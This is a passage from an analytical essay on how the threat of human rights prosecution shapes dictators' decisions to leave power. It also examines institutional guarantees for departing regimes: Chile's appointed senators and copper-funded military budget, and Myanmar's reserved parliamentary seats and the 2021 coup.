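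Hollyer (2011), in *Human Rights Prosecutions and Distinguishing Between Nascent Democracies and Autocracies*, argued that the effect of the threat of prosecution on dictators depends on how they expect their rule to end. Courts rarely reach a ruler in office, so a dictator who expects to die in power risks little by signing a treaty that requires states to punish torturers, while one who might negotiate his way out risks a great deal. Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff therefore expected the harshest rulers to sign most readily, and they found that more repressive autocrats did sign more of these treaties. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) point out that Chad and Congo had signed the Convention against Torture, while the otherwise similar regimes in Zimbabwe and Angola had not.

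Pinochet's history fits this theory well. His government ratified the convention in September 1988, days before a plebiscite it expected to win, and the House of Lords later used it against him.

Hollyer also reported that dictators who signed the treaties stayed in office longer than those who did not, and gave three reasons. The signatories were tougher to begin with, signing made it more dangerous to leave, and it showed the opposition that the ruler meant to stay, which discouraged attempts to remove him. If toughness is most of the explanation, the same men would have lasted without the treaties. Discouraging the opposition could even reduce repression, since the ruler would have fewer challengers to repress. Hollyer concluded that governments should make such agreements regionally or between pairs of countries, and limit membership to new democracies, which benefit most.

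*Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2011) tests this question directly, using Kim and Sikkink's data on prosecutions. Dictatorships were less likely to become democracies when neighbouring countries were trying their former officials, but only if the regime was personalist, with one man dominating it and no strong party or independent army. Prosecutions in neighbouring countries had no relationship with the chance that one dictatorship would replace another. This is consistent with rulers fearing trial, because they are usually tried after democratisation. If prosecutions had merely been common in regions where all regimes were stable, both kinds of transition should have been rarer.

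The full study, *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (Escribà-Folch and Wright 2015), confirmed that personalist regimes were less likely to democratise when their neighbours prosecuted human rights abusers, while other dictatorships were not. The study uses personalist rule as a stand-in for weak guarantees after a transition, because nobody can measure the guarantees themselves across so many regimes.

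The reasoning is that parties and armies can outlive a dictatorship, while a personal network usually cannot. A former ruling party can win seats in elections, and sometimes regain power. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party lost the presidency in 2000 after seven decades and regained it in 2012. In the meantime, its members in congress could vote against laws that threatened them. A professional army keeps its weapons and chain of command, and can make civilian governments hesitate to prosecute, as Argentina's army did in 1987. These guarantees are self-enforcing, meaning they protect the old elite without help from a court or a foreign power. A personalist ruler's supporters owe their positions to him, and when he falls they have no votes or troops to bargain with. They have to rely on other people's promises, which look less reliable when a neighboring country is holding trials.

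Personalist rule is a weak stand-in for a ruler's prospects after losing power, because personalist regimes differ from others in more than this, for example in how often they end in violence. Comparing personalist regimes with and without neighbours that prosecute former rulers removes some of this problem. However, these neighbours are usually new democracies, and democracy tends to spread across borders. In party and military regimes, this pressure towards democracy may have offset some of the effect of rulers' fear of trial, so the lack of an effect there does not prove that those rulers were indifferent to prosecution.

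Escribà-Folch and Wright do not dispute Kim and Sikkink's results. In their view, prosecution makes repression riskier, which restrains officials in new democracies and frightens dictators who are still in power. Ideally, governments would threaten a ruler with punishment while he is deciding whether to repress, then forgive him when he is deciding whether to leave. But a ruler expects to be treated as others were, so he will not believe both the threat and the offer of forgiveness.

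### The case that prosecution prevents more harm than it causes

Rulers who know that mass killing would rule out a safe exile have a reason not to start. Krcmaric's doctoral dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reports that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He sees this drop and the lengthening of some wars as results of the same change, since exile stays available only to rulers with a clean enough record. If he is right, the threat of prosecution prolongs some wars but prevents others or makes them less deadly.

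The evidence for deterrence is weaker than the evidence on exile, because the exile study could compare culpable leaders with other leaders in the same years. Deterrence applies to every leader at once, so researchers have to compare one period with another, and much else changed in the 1990s. For example, the superpowers stopped arming clients in civil wars, and several of the bloodiest regimes of the Cold War had already fallen. Fear of prosecution may therefore explain only part of the drop in atrocities.

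An indictment may also weaken a sitting ruler if his generals decide he has become a liability. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan is an ambiguous example. The ICC issued a warrant for him in 2009 over the killings in Darfur, yet he ruled for another ten years, travelled to friendly countries and never appeared before the court. His army overthrew him in April 2019 after months of protest over bread prices and his long rule. The warrant did not bring him down, but it had left him with few places to go. The generals detained him in Sudan instead of handing him over, perhaps because some of them had commanded forces in Darfur and did not want him to testify.

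Whether a delayed exit does harm also depends on who would take over. Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) criticised both supporters of exile and supporters of a trial for assuming that Libya would improve once Muammar Gaddafi had gone. The rebels had also committed atrocities, and nobody could guarantee that they would stop. This makes it harder to estimate the harm dictators do by staying, but it does not weaken the claim that the threat of prosecution keeps them in office.

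### Rulers and rebels since 2019

*Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) lists Bashar al-Assad of Syria, Gaddafi and Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast as rulers who preferred to cling to power. But on 8 December 2024, as rebels entered Damascus, Assad fled to Moscow. Four months earlier, Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh had flown to India as crowds marched on her residence. The United Nations human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died in the protests before her fall, most of them shot by the security forces. That could put her above Krcmaric's threshold too. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence.

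Two such departures in one year fit Krcmaric's mechanism quite well, although they are some evidence against the idea that culpable leaders have lost the option of exile. He expects exile to fail when other governments can put pressure on the host. Russia and India are both outside the ICC and large enough to ignore most pressure, and Russia's president is himself under an ICC warrant. Assad fought for 13 years before he left, so his case supports the claim about longer wars more than it contradicts the claim about exile.

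There is some evidence that other wanted men choose their refuges in this way. *The Narrowing Path* (Kim, 2024), a workshop paper, covers 452 rebel leaders, 91 of whom went into exile. Leaders responsible for serious crimes fled more often when their home country was more exposed to international justice, through its own laws, its treaties or the ICC's involvement. Since the spread of trials, they have also chosen destinations with a lower risk of prosecution, while other rebel leaders have not.

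International justice thus seems to push rebels abroad and keep rulers at home. A ruler is safest where he commands the police, but a rebel may face prosecution at home as well as abroad. Once treaties or foreign courts make it hard for his government to offer an amnesty, the rebel has less to gain by negotiating. He may also be able to continue his war after he leaves, since 75 of the 91 exiles were still leading their movements from abroad. However, countries that ratify many treaties may also have more effective police, which would drive rebels out regardless of international law. Kim weights the cases to make them comparable, but such a difference is hard to remove completely.

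Rulers who stay in their country after leaving office depend on their successors for protection from prosecution. Rodrigo Duterte, the elected president of the Philippines until 2022, withdrew his country from the ICC, and his daughter became vice-president under Ferdinand Marcos's son. When the two families fell out, he lost that protection. In March 2025 the police arrested Duterte in Manila, and within a day he was flown to The Hague to face charges over killings in his war on drugs.

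### Whether a promise of safety would change the choice

The clearest sign that fear of trial can keep a ruler in office comes from the Gambia. Yahya Jammeh, who took power in a 1994 coup, lost the election of December 2016 and conceded on television the next day. A senior figure in the winning coalition then told the *Guardian* that Jammeh would face prosecution within a year, and two days later Jammeh withdrew his concession. He blamed errors in the count, which the electoral commission had corrected, so the interview may not have been the reason. He left for Equatorial Guinea in January 2017, after West African troops had crossed the border and regional leaders had promised to work to protect him. It is hard to know whether the troops or the promise alone would have been enough.

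The United States could not by itself grant the amnesty that Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela reportedly wanted. In 2019 John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, hoped that Maduro would accept a comfortable exile, as Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch recall, but Maduro stayed. In late 2025, with American warships off his coast, he reportedly offered to leave in return for a full amnesty that would also end the ICC's investigation. The United States could have dropped its own drug charges, but it had no power over the court. US forces seized him in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York for trial.

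Some rulers stay because they overestimate their chances of surviving. Saddam Hussein rejected exile in March 2003, when Bush gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq, and captured Iraqi officials later said that he had not expected American troops to go all the way to Baghdad. In the invented example at the start, a ruler who is sure enough that he will survive stays whatever his enemies promise him. If many dictators overestimate their chances, the threat of prosecution and offers of immunity both influence their decisions less than the statistics suggest.

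The statistics cannot show why a dictator stayed, because they record who left but not what they were offered. Mediators make offers of immunity in private and often deny them afterwards. A dictator who stays may have refused a sound guarantee, received an unreliable one or received none. Studies of exile and democratisation treat all three cases alike, although only the last two support the argument that the threat of prosecution blocked a deal.

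Even a sound guarantee from a new government or a host country does not bind the ICC. The UN Security Council can suspend an ICC case, but only for 12 months at a time, and must vote again for each renewal.

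## Appointed legislators: Chile's senators and Myanmar's reserved quarter of parliament

Successors and host countries can break a promise of immunity, so some departing regimes have also asked for votes in the parliament that could revoke it. Here, a reserved seat is one that an institution, such as an army or a supreme court, fills without an election. Seats that a law sets aside for women or ethnic minorities are different, because voters or parties still choose who fills them.

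A few appointed members can block a great deal when they vote together. Suppose that they hold a share a of the seats and that a decision needs a share t of all the votes. The elected members can then decide without them only if a share of

t / (1 − a)

of the elected members agree. With a fifth of the seats appointed, a simple majority takes 62.5 percent of the elected members, and a two-thirds majority takes 83 percent. When a is larger than 1 − t, the result is above 1, and the elected members lose even if every one of them votes the same way. Chile's appointed senators made change difficult in this sense, while Myanmar's soldiers in parliament made some changes impossible.

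### Chile's nine senators

Chile's 1980 constitution split the power to appoint nine senators among the Supreme Court, the National Security Council and the president. The Supreme Court chose two of its former judges and a former comptroller general, the state's auditor. The National Security Council, on which the heads of the armed forces and police had a majority, chose four retired commanders, one each from the army, navy, air force and national police. The president chose a former minister and a former university rector. Each senator served for eight years and could not be recalled. Pinochet was still president when the seats were first filled, and the Supreme Court was loyal to him, so none of the nine came from the opposition.

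The opposition tried to abolish the appointed seats before it took office. Montes and Vial report that in April 1989 National Renewal, the more moderate of the two parties that had supported Pinochet, joined the opposition in proposing this, but the government refused. National Renewal then suggested diluting the appointed seats with more elected senators, and the constitutional reform of July 1989 raised their number from 26 to 38. This cut the appointed share from about 26 percent of the Senate to 19 percent.

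In the December 1989 election the Concertación, the coalition of centre and left parties that had defeated Pinochet in the plebiscite, won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, and the right won 16. When all nine appointed senators sided with the right, the coalition lost by 25 votes to 22. The table shows how many votes the coalition needed for different decisions if every senator took part.

| Decision | Share of senators | Votes needed in the Senate of 47 | Votes needed if only the 38 elected senators had sat |
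|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | More than half | 24 | 20 |
| Organic law, such as the rules on elections and officers' careers | Four-sevenths | 27 | 22 |
| Most constitutional amendments | Three-fifths | 29 | 23 |
| Amendments to protected chapters, such as the one on the armed forces | Two-thirds | 32 | 26 |

With 22 votes in a fully elected Senate, the coalition could have passed ordinary laws alone. It could also have rewritten the organic laws, since its 69 of the 120 deputies were the exact minimum for four-sevenths of the lower house. But it would still have been one Senate vote short of amending even the less protected parts of the constitution. The appointed senators therefore mainly protected the laws that Pinochet's government had left behind, including the 1978 amnesty, because the right could block constitutional amendments without them.

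The right owed much of that strength to the binominal electoral system, which the military government introduced before it left. Every constituency elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it got more than twice as many votes as the next list. Cumplido Cereceda, Aylwin's justice minister, explains in *Reforma constitucional en Chile* (2006) that the second-placed coalition needed only about 34 percent of the vote to take half the seats. In western Santiago in 1989, the two Senate candidates from Aylwin's coalition came first and second with about 31 percent each. Jaime Guzmán, who had helped write the constitution, got 17 percent. His list's total was nearly 33 percent, more than half of the coalition's 62, so he won the second seat instead of Ricardo Lagos, the future president.

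The right won about 35 percent of the national Senate vote. The binominal system turned this into 42 percent of the elected seats, and the appointed senators raised it to 53 percent of the whole Senate. The coalition's share of the elected seats was also slightly larger than its share of the vote, because the system favours the two largest lists. To govern without the right, the coalition needed to win both seats in five more of the 19 constituencies than the right did, but it managed only three more.

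The veto forced the government to bargain but did not paralyse it. In 1990, for example, Aylwin raised taxes with National Renewal's votes. Montes and Vial think some of the coalition's leaders found the Senate convenient. These leaders wanted to keep investors calm, inflation low and soldiers in their barracks, and they could blame an undemocratic Senate when they did not meet demands for higher wages or for trials. They did oppose the seats, but the Senate's convenience may help explain why they didn't press harder against them in 1989, when the regime had just lost a plebiscite.

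### How the seats lost their value

During the 1990s the governments of Aylwin and his successor, Eduardo Frei, tried at least four times to remove the authoritarian enclaves from the constitution. Each attempt failed for lack of votes from the right, especially from the Independent Democratic Union (UDI), the party closest to Pinochet.

The appointed seats began to shift towards the coalition in 1998, when the first eight-year terms ended. Frei named two of the new senators. The Supreme Court filled the comptroller's seat with Enrique Silva Cimma, who had been Aylwin's foreign minister, so the coalition could count on three of the nine. Former presidents who had served at least six years also sat in the Senate for life. Pinochet took such a seat in March 1998, but Frei took one two years later, and his successor, Lagos, could expect another in 2006. After Pinochet gave up his seat in 2002,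 the two sides were about level, with 24 senators each.

All nine appointed seats would fall vacant again in 2006. If the coalition kept its 20 elected senators and won the presidency again, two former presidents and the new president's two nominees would bring it to 24 votes in a Senate of 49. One sympathetic appointee from the Supreme Court or the National Security Council would then give it a majority. This was likely because by then Concertación presidents had helped to choose many of the judges and all the commanders. Montes and Vial concluded in 2005 that the constitution would soon do the right more harm than good.

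The right had other reasons to give up the appointed seats. Pinochet's arrest in London had damaged him, and American investigators later found more than a hundred secret bank accounts holding over 15 million dollars. Joaquín Lavín, the right's candidate, nearly won the presidency in January 2000 after distancing himself from the dictatorship, and the right learned that defending it lost votes. In July 2000 senators from both right-wing parties introduced their own bill to abolish the appointed seats. This was four months after Frei took his seat for life, which fits Montes and Vial's explanation, but it was also four months after Pinochet came home from London in disgrace, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

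The bill took five years because the coalition wanted it to include more, such as the president's power to dismiss commanders. The Senate approved a combined text in November 2004 and the lower house in May 2005. In July MercoPress (2005) reported that Congress had passed the amendments unanimously, and Lagos announced that the transition to democracy was over. The final vote, at a joint session on 16 August, may not have been unanimous, since MercoPress's *Chilean Congress ends with military tutelage* (2005) says only that Congress approved the amendments "overwhelmingly". The appointed and lifetime seats disappeared in March 2006, sixteen years after the return of elected government.

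The right did not give up the binominal system, which rewarded whichever coalition came second and still worked in the right's favour. Cumplido Cereceda pointed out in 2006 that neither coalition could expect to win enough seats under that system to replace it alone, so any change would need another agreement between them. Congress replaced it in 2015, nine years after the end of the appointed seats, which had favoured whoever controlled the appointments.

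### Myanmar's constitution of 2008

Myanmar's generals designed a veto that would stay with the army whoever won elections. A convention under their control worked on the constitution, with long interruptions, from 1993 to 2007. The junta held the referendum in May 2008, days after a cyclone had killed more than 100,000 people, and announced that 92 percent had voted in favour. The constitution lets the armed forces run their own affairs, and it also gives them a share in civilian government:

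- Reserved seats. The commander-in-chief names 110 of the 440 members of the lower house and 56 of the 224 in the upper house. They are serving officers, and he can replace them whenever he likes.
- Three ministries. The president must appoint the commander's nominees as ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. The home affairs minister runs the police.
- A vice-president. The military members nominate one of three candidates for president. The whole parliament chooses among the three, and the two losers become vice-presidents.
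- Emergency powers. If violence threatens the country's sovereignty, the president can declare an emergency and transfer legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander. The president must first consult the National Defence and Security Council, where the army's side has six of the eleven seats.
- Immunity. Nobody may bring proceedings against the former juntas, their members or their government for acts done in the course of their duties.

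An amendment needs the votes of more than 75 percent of all members of parliament. Some sections also need the approval of more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum. The army holds 166 of the 664 seats, exactly a quarter, which leaves 498 for elected members. More than 75 percent means at least 499 votes, so a party that won every elected seat would still be one vote short.

The immunity clause is therefore much more secure than Chile's amnesty decree was. It began as a self-amnesty, but no elected majority can repeal it, and judges whom the army distrusted would have little room to read it narrowly. The holders of the reserved seats can also block cuts to those seats, because cuts require an amendment too.

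The seats also help the army choose the president, which takes only a simple majority. In a full parliament that is 333 votes, so a party allied with the army needs 167 elected members, about a third of those elected, while the army's opponents need 333, about two-thirds.

### Two landslides and a failed amendment

The army created the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) in 2010, and the party won that year's election easily because Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy boycotted it. A former general, Thein Sein, became president in 2011. The League took part in the November 2015 election and won about 390 of the 491 contested seats, while the USDP won 41. The League then held 59 percent of all seats in parliament, counting the soldiers' seats in the total. This was enough to choose the president and pass laws but far from enough to amend the constitution.

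The League still tried to amend the constitution. In March 2020 parliament voted on its proposal to reduce the army's share of seats to 15 percent after the next election, then to 10 and 5 percent after the following two. Another proposal would have lowered the threshold for amendments and counted only elected members. The main proposals won a clear majority but fell short of the existing threshold, and only minor changes of wording passed. The League knew it lacked the votes, so it probably wanted to show voters, eight months before an election, that the army was blocking reform.

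In November 2020 the League did even better, winning 396 of the 476 contested seats. The USDP won 33, and would have needed about 156 to choose the president together with the army's members.

### The coup and its possible causes

On 1 February 2021, hours before the new lower house was due to meet, soldiers detained Aung San Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. Myint Swe, the vice-president whom the army's members of parliament had nominated, became acting president, declared an emergency and transferred power to the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing. The generals called this constitutional, but the presidency was vacant only because they had arrested the president. Win Myint later told a court that officers had demanded he resign on grounds of ill health and that he had refused. The constitution normally allows an emergency to last a year, with two extensions of six months,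 but the junta extended this one until July 2025.

Fear of losing their veto is a weak explanation for the generals' coup, since no election result could have taken the veto away and the vote of March 2020 had just shown that it worked. But the League had found ways around the constitution. It created the post of State Counsellor for Aung San Suu Kyi, moved the department that runs local administration from the army's home affairs ministry to a civilian one in 2018, and never convened the National Defence and Security Council. The generals may have expected five more years of this, but Fearon and Francois doubt that such overreach caused the coup, and none of these steps affected the army's command or its seats.

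Min Aung Hlaing's own position better explains the date of the coup. He would reach 65, the retirement age for his post, in July 2021, and his tenure had already been extended once. He could have stayed in power as president, but the election had left the USDP far too weak to elect him, and the new parliament was about to choose someone else. After the coup, the army removed the age limit. United Nations investigators had also called in 2018 for his prosecution over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017. The constitution's immunity clause protects the juntas that ruled before 2011 and probably does not cover that campaign, and no clause could protect him abroad.

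The personal explanation also does not easily account for the other generals, whose support the commander needed to carry out a coup. They were not all about to retire, and they had a comfortable arrangement to lose. Perhaps they obeyed out of discipline, or because he had chosen most of them. That he took power himself does not prove he acted for himself, since a commander acting for the army would probably have done the same.

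The generals may also have misread the voters. On election day Min Aung Hlaing said he would accept the result, which suggests that he expected a better one. The army then claimed to have found more than 10 million errors on the voter lists, equal to over a quarter of the electorate. The election commission rejected the claim, and independent observers had found no problems large enough to have changed the outcome. Officers who mostly talked to one another may have sincerely disbelieved the result of 33 seats. Pinochet and his advisers had also misjudged the 1988 plebiscite.

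No general has given a credible account of the decision. Misjudgment and personal interest fit together as explanations, because a commander who had counted on the USDP to make him president would have learned only in November that he had eight months left in his post. Both could explain the decision even if the reserved seats were not under threat.

### Parliament after the elections of 2025–26

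Soldiers put down peaceful protests with deadly force, and many protesters then took up arms beside ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. The monitoring group ACLED estimates that the war has killed more than 100,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar announces by-elections expanding parliament writ* (2026). The junta dissolved the League in 2023 after the party refused to register under new rules.

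In December 2025 and January 2026, the junta held elections in 263 of the country's 330 townships, without the main opposition parties. The USDP won 339 seats, according to WTOP News' *Myanmar’s parliament meets for first time in 5 years* (2026). Cancelled voting left parliament with 586 members, but the army still filled all 166 of its reserved seats, so its share rose from 25 percent to 28. Together, the army and the USDP hold 86 percent of seats. Before the coup, the reserved seats let the army obstruct an elected majority, but the USDP now gives it a majority even without them.

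On 3 April 2026 parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes. The constitution forbids a president to command the armed forces, so he had to hand the command he had held since 2011 to General Ye Win Oo, a close aide, according to Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar's parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge* (2026). Like a departing ruler, though to a lesser degree, Min Aung Hlaing now depends for his safety on someone else who commands the troops. He seems aware of this, and Outlook India's *Myanmar Parliament Convenes After 2021 Coup As Military Keeps Tight Control* (2026) reports that some experts see a new five-member Union Consultative Council as his way of keeping control over both the army and the civilian government. In September he joined the USDP, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026).

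He has also asked parliament to amend the constitution. On 5 November 2026 it agreed without opposition to form a committee on 43 changes he had sent in July, some of which came out of talks with armed ethnic groups, according to DVB Burmese (2026). The sections DVB Burmese lists include the rule that keeps presidents out of party activities and the one on appointing the commander-in-chief, but not the reserved seats or the 75 percent threshold, which the army's side now has the votes to change but no reason to.

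The war continues, and Aung San Suu Kyi is still in detention. The election commission has called by-elections for April 2027 in 39 constituencies. In a third of them, it cancelled voting last time because of the fighting. In November 2026 ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian states, was still withholding full political representation from Myanmar, according to *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026). The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court asked for a warrant against Min Aung Hlaing in 2024, and his new office does not protect him from that court.

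### Why one veto faded and the other ended in a coup

Elections could slowly change who filled Chile's appointed seats. The elected president named two senators and had a say in choosing the judges and commanders who named or influenced the choice of the other seven. After three terms in government, the Concertación was close to controlling a device that its enemies had built against it. In Myanmar, the commander alone names the soldiers in parliament, and his side has a majority on the council that must approve his successor. The League could not have gained any of those seats, however long it governed. The generals may have thought this made their guarantee stronger, but it also left them with no reason to negotiate the veto away.

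The two vetoes also served different groups. Chile's appointed senators protected parties that could win elections and so could do without the seats. By 2000 the right's candidate had come within three points of the presidency. In Myanmar, the army-backed USDP won 7 percent of the contested seats in 2020, so the army and a commander who wanted to be president could expect little from open politics.

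Chile's army was also less able to return to power than Myanmar's. Pinochet commanded it until 1998 and threatened to end the new democracy if anyone touched his men. Montes and Vial doubt that he could have carried this out, because he lacked support at home and abroad and the economy depended on foreign trade and investment. After he retired, the appointed senators no longer had the army's backing, because his successors wanted to restore its reputation and had little interest in defending seats for retired officers. In Myanmar, the commander of the armed forces also controlled the veto in parliament.

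Myanmar's constitution therefore restrained the elected government far more than it restrained the army. For five years the League mostly kept to the constitution's terms and lost every vote to change them. This did not protect it, because by 2021 the commander wanted something that the army's veto over constitutional change could not give him. He imitated the procedure in the constitution's emergency clause, though he could have acted without one.

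The generals would probably not have agreed to open up the system without these powers. As the model by Fearon and Francois implies, an army strong enough to leave power safely is also strong enough to return. Aung San Suu Kyi's party had little choice about the terms, and ten years of partial civilian rule may still have been better than none. But the guarantee protected the army from the voters, who got no comparable protection in return.

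## Guaranteed military budgets and command beyond civilian control

Seats in parliament can protect an army from hostile laws, but an army also needs money every year and commanders whom politicians cannot replace at will. Budget floors and earmarked revenues provide the money, and command autonomy protects the commanders. An earmarked revenue is income from a named source, such as a state company's sales, that goes to the armed forces without an annual vote.

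A budget floor keeps military funding in the annual budget, where deputies can see it and debate anything above the minimum. An earmark bypasses the budget, so it can grow without anyone's consent, but it also shrinks when its revenue source does. Command autonomy, unlike either funding guarantee, keeps a general in his post when the president wants him out. It also preserves the army's ability to threaten the government, which makes politicians more careful about interfering with its funding.

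### Chile's copper money

Chile's armed forces left power in March 1990 with an amnesty, a guaranteed budget and command beyond civilian control. The budget guarantee came from the copper law, which was much older than the dictatorship. It dates from 1958, when Argentine marines landed on Snipe, a disputed islet in the far south, and it paid for weapons with a 15 percent tax on copper profits. At first it guaranteed little. Carrasco Astudillo (2025), in *La paralización del mecanismo de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas*, recounts that President Eduardo Frei Montalva withheld about 69 million dollars of this money between 1965 and 1970. In 1969 General Roberto Viaux shut himself in a Santiago barracks with his troops to protest against poor pay and equipment.

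Pinochet's government made the law much stronger. It replaced the tax on profits with a levy of 10 percent on export revenue, according to Tufts University's *Chile’s Milicogate Scandal*, so the state copper company, Codelco, had to pay even in a year when it lost money. In 1985 the government doubled the guaranteed minimum from 90 million dollars a year to 180 million, as Kelly, Lopes and Tian, in *Transparency in military expenditure data*, report. The text was secret until December 2016, when the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2016), printed it. Its main rules were:

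- Codelco's exports of copper and by-products yielded 10 percent of their value for the armed forces, in dollars.
- If this came to less than the minimum, the treasury paid the difference. From 1987 the minimum rose with wholesale prices in the United States.
- The money went in equal parts to secret accounts for the army, navy and air force, and stayed out of the national accounts.
- The services could spend it only on buying and maintaining weapons and equipment.

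The junta set a minimum military budget in the organic law on the armed forces, which it published on 27 February 1990, twelve days before it handed over power. The law required every government to spend at least as much as in 1989, adjusted for inflation, on the ordinary budget, which pays for salaries, food and fuel. Changing either this law or the copper law required a four-sevenths vote in both houses.

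The 10 percent copper levy equaled its original minimum of 180 million dollars a year when exports were 1.8 billion. If exports fell to 1.2 billion, the levy yielded 120 million and the treasury added 60 million. When the levy exceeded the minimum, the forces kept all of it. Grimes and Pion-Berlin, in *Power Relations, Coalitions, and Rent Control*, put Codelco's payment for 2011 at 1.6 billion dollars, which implies exports of about 16 billion. The minimum was adjusted for American wholesale prices, which had risen by about 80 percent since 1985, so by then it was around 320 million, and the forces received five times as much. Press reports such as Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* still gave the unadjusted minimum of 180 million.

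A finance ministry normally has leverage over an army because it can withhold money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary military budget is 1,000 million dollars, the floor is 900 million and the copper levy brings in another 300 million. The ministry can threaten to withhold 100 million out of 1,300 million, or just under 8 percent. If the copper price triples, the levy yields 900 million. Even if the ministry then cuts the ordinary budget to the floor, the forces have 1,800 million, 38 percent more than before. The ministry can't hold the total down or move the windfall to schools.

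Grimes and Pion-Berlin argue that a levy like this can nullify a government's leverage. Chile's case was a little less extreme. Copper money averaged 29 percent of the military budget between 2000 and 2016 and peaked at 53 percent in 2006, but it could not pay salaries, so the ministry kept control of the spending that soldiers notice most. Carrasco Astudillo adds that the ministers of finance and defence had to approve each use of the money by decree. When copper prices soared in 2004, the defence minister, Michelle Bachelet, and other civilian leaders wanted the services to pay off old arms debts first, FlightGlobal reported. By 2012 the unspent money had reached an estimated 4 billion dollars. Ministers could apparently slow the spending, but they could not use the money for anything else.

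### Pinochet's last eight years in command

Under Chile's 1980 constitution, each service commander had a four-year term, and the president could dismiss one early only with the agreement of the National Security Council. After 1989 the council's eight members were the president, the heads of the Senate and the Supreme Court, the comptroller general and the four commanders, including the head of the police. A majority was five votes, so a dismissal needed the support of at least one commander. A transitional clause exempted the commanders already in office from the normal term, which let Pinochet lead the army until March 1998.

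The organic law extended this autonomy to the lower ranks. The president signed the appointment, promotion and retirement of officers, but only on the commander's proposal (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, *Ley Orgánica Constitucional de las Fuerzas Armadas*, 1990). Boards of officers judged candidates in secret, and no outside body could review their reasons. The president could reject a nominee but not propose one. In 1997 Eduardo Frei, the son of Frei Montalva, refused to promote Jaime Lepe, a brigadier linked to the 1976 murder of Carmelo Soria, a United Nations official.

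Pinochet twice used his position to intimidate the government when investigators came close to his family and his officers. In 1989 the army had paid his elder son about three million dollars for a struggling arms company. A committee of deputies began investigating the payment in 1990, while other inquiries examined an illegal savings scheme run by army officers. The government was also sounding Pinochet out about early retirement. On 19 December 1990 the army put its troops on alert in barracks across the country, calling it a "liaison exercise". The deputies finished their work without accusing Pinochet himself.

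By 1993 the cheques were before the courts, and a judge wanted to question several generals. On 28 May, while President Aylwin was travelling in northern Europe, the government newspaper *La Nación* reported that the case had reopened. Generals met that day at army headquarters, across from the presidential palace, while commandos in combat dress and black berets stood guard outside. Chileans call the episode the *boinazo*, from *boina*, the Spanish word for beret. Ministers negotiated with the army over the following weeks about the cheques and human rights trials. In 1995 Frei asked the state's lawyers to drop the case for "reasons of state".

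The 1978 amnesty did not cover a payment made in 1989, and nobody had promised to protect Pinochet's son. Sutter thought that an army's ability to return to power could hold politicians to a bargain, but Pinochet used it to get more than the bargain gave him. He risked little by trying, because the president could not dismiss him. The army had less success against a final court judgment. In May 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, over the murder of Orlando Letelier. Military resistance delayed his imprisonment by almost five months but did not prevent it.

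### How Chile's guarantees ended

Command autonomy weakened as Pinochet's generation retired. His successors served single four-year terms, and an officer aged 50 in 2000 had been 23 at the time of the coup. In 2004 the army commander, Juan Emilio Cheyre, accepted the army's institutional responsibility for past abuses. The constitutional reform of 2005, which also abolished the appointed senators, gave presidents the power to remove any commander and made the National Security Council an advisory body, as MercoPress reported. Promotion rules changed less, and the version of the organic law in force in 2014 still required the commander's proposal for promotions and barred outside review of the boards.

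The budget floor mattered less each year, even without being repealed. Chile's economy grew by about 7 percent a year for most of the 1990s, and at that rate a sum fixed in real terms falls to 58 percent of its original share of the economy after eight years. The copper levy grew with exports and prices, so it remained valuable to the armed forces much longer.

Bachelet, by then president, proposed to replace the levy in 2009. The armed forces objected that her bill guaranteed no minimum funding, and it never came to a vote. President Sebastián Piñera, of the centre-right, sent a similar bill to Congress in 2011. It won 91 of 120 votes in the lower house the next year, but senators from his own side refused to put it to a vote. Grimes and Pion-Berlin think the right defended the levy because it feared a public debate in which it would have to justify large military budgets against spending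 on health and education.

Corruption and falling copper prices made the levy harder to defend. Investigators found that officers had spent copper money on vehicle repairs that never took place. Kelly and colleagues estimated losses from irregular purchases between 2010 and 2014 at 5 million dollars, and a later analysis by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI put them at 11 million. Codelco was in deficit and needed new capital from the state, partly to pay the military. In July 2019 Congress abolished the copper law, which Piñera had called "absurd", according to Euronews (2019).

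Chile's armed forces have already lost their direct claim on copper revenue, although Codelco is still paying the levy. According to SIPRI, the levy stays at 10 percent until 2028, then falls by 2.5 points a year and disappears in 2032. The money now goes into the general budget. Congress votes on military investment through a Multi-year Fund, which started with 55 percent of the surplus in the old copper accounts, and a smaller fund covers war and other emergencies. The new law also kept a funding floor, so after a transitional period the yearly contribution to the Multi-year Fund may not fall below the average of the previous six years.

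That floor was easy to suspend. The budget laws for 2022, 2023 and 2024 each postponed the minimum contribution and the transfer of the old copper money, and the 2025 budget did so for the emergency fund. Carrasco Astudillo thinks this is probably unconstitutional, because an annual budget should not override a permanent law, although he accepts that the forces still got money for weapons by other routes. The government published the detailed rules, dated May 2024, only in February 2026, in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba reglamento de financiamiento de las capacidades estratégicas de la Defensa Nacional* (2026). The 2026 budget bill gave the Multi-year Fund about 490 million dollars, according to *Fondo Plurianual para las Capacidades Estratégicas de la Defensa*, from Chile's budget office, Dipres. That is less than a third of the copper money of 2011.

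Frei Montalva had also held back money that the law reserved for the forces, and his officers mutinied. Carrasco Astudillo raised his objection in a law journal. Chile's politicians can now ignore a legal minimum for military spending with much less fear of the army.

### Ecuador's oil levy

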